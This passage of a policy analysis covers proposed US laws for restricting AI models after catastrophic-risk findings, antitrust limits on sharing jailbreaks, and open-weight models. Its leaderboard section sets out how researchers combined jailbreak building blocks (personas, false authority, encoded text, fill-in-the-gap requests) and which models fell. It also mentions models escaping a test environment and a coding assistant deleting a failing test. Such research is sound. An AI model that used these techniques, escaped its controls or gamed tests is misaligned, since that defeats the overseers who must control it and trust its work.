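1. The Commerce secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary may skip this if there is no time, but must explain why in writing.
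2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It has to describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them, and it lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
4. The secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.
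5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

In June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and a letter with no details. Under the bill, they would have to give the company reasons and a way to get the order lifted, but they would not necessarily act faster. Anthropic regained full use of its models after 18 days, while a developer that requested a hearing on the first day could wait 30 days for the decision. In the meantime, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The quickest route would be to ask the secretary to rescind the order, since the secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

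Commerce might also have struggled to justify the June order under this test. A catastrophic risk must involve death or damage on the same scale as under the California and New York laws. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic found that other public models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. But a separate exclusion covers public information only if it is accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". Officials could therefore argue that a competitor's chatbot doesn't count as a public source. Congress should settle this in advance, because the seriousness of many jailbreaks depends on it.

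The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop Commerce from using export controls for the same purpose. A commerce secretary could still cite a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence might get the model, which Lutnick cited in June. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

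The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger in one respect, because the secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, so a jailbreak that had harmed nobody would not be enough. But the bill defines an incident broadly, to include a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The secretary's response must be proportionate, but the bill does not require notice or a hearing first, and a petition fails if the secretary does not answer it within five days.

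Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) told CNBC in August that the hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill this year. Yet the bill's definition leaves out events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. This exclusion may not cover the escape, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so Lieu's staff may not have considered such a case. They could correct it with one sentence. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects more generally that lawmakers have left unclear who may use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use is justified. Lieu's bill answers the first question but only partly answers the other two.

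The FRONTIER Act also supplies the standards and means of appeal that the five senators asked about when they wrote to the administration on August 3. But it would not help officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, because it sets a threshold for catastrophe without providing a way to grade the jailbreaks that might lead to one.

### After the November elections

Many observers expected the June draft to fail in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

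They would do so in a different Congress, because Democrats won both houses in November. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, which should help. Its clause on state law may be harder to keep. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new clause is much narrower than that ban, but it is permanent.

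### Four models, one set of attacks

A general rule is more useful if attackers can easily move from a well-protected model to a weaker one. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested this by trying the same jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

The researchers began with 67 building blocks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some contain the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical book. Others give the model a persona, claim false authority, or disguise the text in a code. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

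They tried these jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests covering five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they started each jailbreak on a few requests and continued only if it did well. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
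|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About 77% of the tester's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend searching for a jailbreak, not the black-market price of one. For hacking alone, the cost for Grok fell to $24.

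The researchers checked their automatic scoring against human judgements of 600 answers, and the two agreed 89% of the time. The software wrongly counted a failed attack as a success in only 2.3% of cases but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so it probably understated how vulnerable the models were. A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but work better against strong defences. Finding no universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5 is secure, and the study was not designed to find narrow ones like the Amazon researchers' technique.

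The results also offer no evidence that the June bargain made Anthropic's models safer. The team found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, and both models came out before the shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had apparently built good defences without a government threat. By contrast, Google and SpaceXAI, which had the two weakest models in the test, are among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

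An attacker needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, someone who could use Grok instead would still need only $58. FAR.AI's results don't show whether Grok is good enough, because they measure whether models gave detailed answers to harmful requests, not whether the answers would work or how much a novice would gain from them. Rules that bind only Anthropic mostly move attackers to another company when a weaker model can do the job, but extra safeguards on Fable 5 still help against attacks that only a model of its class can carry out.

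This is a strong argument for a general rule requiring every developer to defend against known, cheap attacks. Such a rule would remove the $58 option. FAR.AI says the necessary defences are public and already in use elsewhere, so developers would need money and engineering to comply, but no new science. FAR.AI has an interest in promoting its own standard, and it tests models for OpenAI and other developers, but another laboratory could check its results by repeating the experiment.

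### When competitors may agree

Companies that build a common standard have to talk to their competitors, and US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The legal risk depends on what they agree to. If OpenAI sends Google a jailbreak, both can fix their models and keep competing. A shared severity scale resembles other technical standards, which courts usually accept unless members use them to shut out rivals. An agreement to hold back new models until everyone has fixed a flaw is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

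On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both are partly right, because members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks without a waiver but would take a much larger risk if they jointly delayed their models.

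The suit is about the pace of development, but it may make lawyers more cautious about sharing flaws as well. Just Security argues that this uncertainty does harm because researchers who find a risk affecting other companies' models need to share it quickly. If legal review delays a warning by three weeks, attackers may act before it arrives.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 to protect such cooperation. A House version followed the same day, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) explains that the Senate bill gives developers an affirmative defence if they work together in good faith and only on specified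 security risks. Developers could still face lawsuits and would have to prove in court that they met the conditions. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists written notice to the Justice Department among these conditions and also mentions limited joint delays or restrictions.

Representative Bob Latta had proposed stronger protection in June. Under his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), such cooperation would not violate antitrust law, even when companies coordinated a delay. This would give companies more certainty, but it would also let them more easily disguise an agreement not to compete as a safety measure.

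Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance is quicker than legislation and harder to abuse. It is probably enough for sharing jailbreaks and agreeing on how serious they are, where the legal risk is already low. But it only indicates when the government is likely to sue, and would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. If several companies ever need to delay their models together, it would be safer for officials to order the delay under a statute than for competitors to arrange it among themselves.

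### Small developers, open models and Chinese competitors

More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework, arguing that secret terms favour the companies that know them, as Stan reported. Smaller and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the August briefings. A start-up can't prepare for what officials will ask if it doesn't know what that is. The government could answer this objection by publishing the procedure and keeping only the test questions and customers' names secret.

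Public rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. The FRONTIER Act therefore has three tiers. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a report on each new model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending face continuous checks by a licensed verifier.

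A developer has to exceed both the spending and sales figures to reach a tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on training but sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties, even though its model might be as dangerous as any other. Spending alone would be a better test, because a company with enough money to train such a model can also afford an audit.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because anyone can copy the weights once a developer has published them, and neither an order nor a kill switch can bring the copies back. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against one model also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on its outputs. That would help against a company that renamed its model, but not against an anonymous user with a copy. The White House framework leaves out open-weight models.

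Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, were weak against chemical, biological and cyber requests. FAR.AI's leaderboard team used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of its harmful test questions and sample answers. The team also chose open-weight models to rate some of the questions because closed models often refused.

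OpenAI replies that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier, and that safety rules should not become a way of restricting them. This is reasonable for most open models today. But testing before release would matter more for an open model at the frontier than for a hosted one, because the developer could not correct a mistake later. A general rule should therefore cover open models above the capability threshold and exempt the rest. Applying the rule to hosted models would still give defenders more time, until an open model could do the same things.

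Customers might also turn to Chinese models, as Alex Stamos warned in July about security companies. An American rule can't bind a developer in China, though it could apply to anyone selling access to its models in the United States. Still, a business can plan for a 30-day review with a known end, but not for losing a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did on June 12. Predictable rules might therefore keep more foreign customers than the present system does, even if they were somewhat stricter.

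### Retaliation

Officials with wide discretion can use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The Brennan Center cites the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge concluded was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Officials can also use their discretion to favour a company. The Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

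Officials need some discretion, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. But they do not need to keep their reasons secret or judge their own decisions. The FRONTIER Act addresses secrecy by requiring written findings, publication of final orders and a copy of every order for Congress within three days. It does less to stop officials from judging their own decisions. The secretary who issues the order also chooses the hearing officer and appoints the under secretary who would run the rest of the system. An independent judge could hold the hearing within the same 30 days, and a company that had quarrelled with the administration would have more reason to trust the result.

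### What a general rule would need

A compulsory system needs a new statute. Mark and Scher argue that an approval system based on older laws would probably fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The export-control statute is a poor basis for such a system because Congress wrote it to control what leaves the country, not what Americans may use.

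Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval system for models under the First Amendment if it had proper procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling. If courts treated a model's release as speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary judicial review would be the law's weakest point. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within days.

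For advance access, the statute should set a maximum number of days for the whole review, including any period reserved for trusted partners. If officials miss the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model. Testers would need versions of the model with and without safeguards, and would have to protect them from theft. For jailbreaks, Congress could require that any above a stated level of severity be reported within a fixed number of hours, and have an outside grader settle disputes over severity. Congress would have to write both conditions, since the bills of 2026 contain neither.

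Officials also need to be able to both raise and lower the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act lets them raise its computing threshold but never lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could stay outside the law. The bill allows 180 days to write the first detailed rules. The best models' hacking ability would more than double in that time at the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February.

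Congress would also have to pay for enough staff. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has cut about a third of the workforce at CISA, the agency that would carry out the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.
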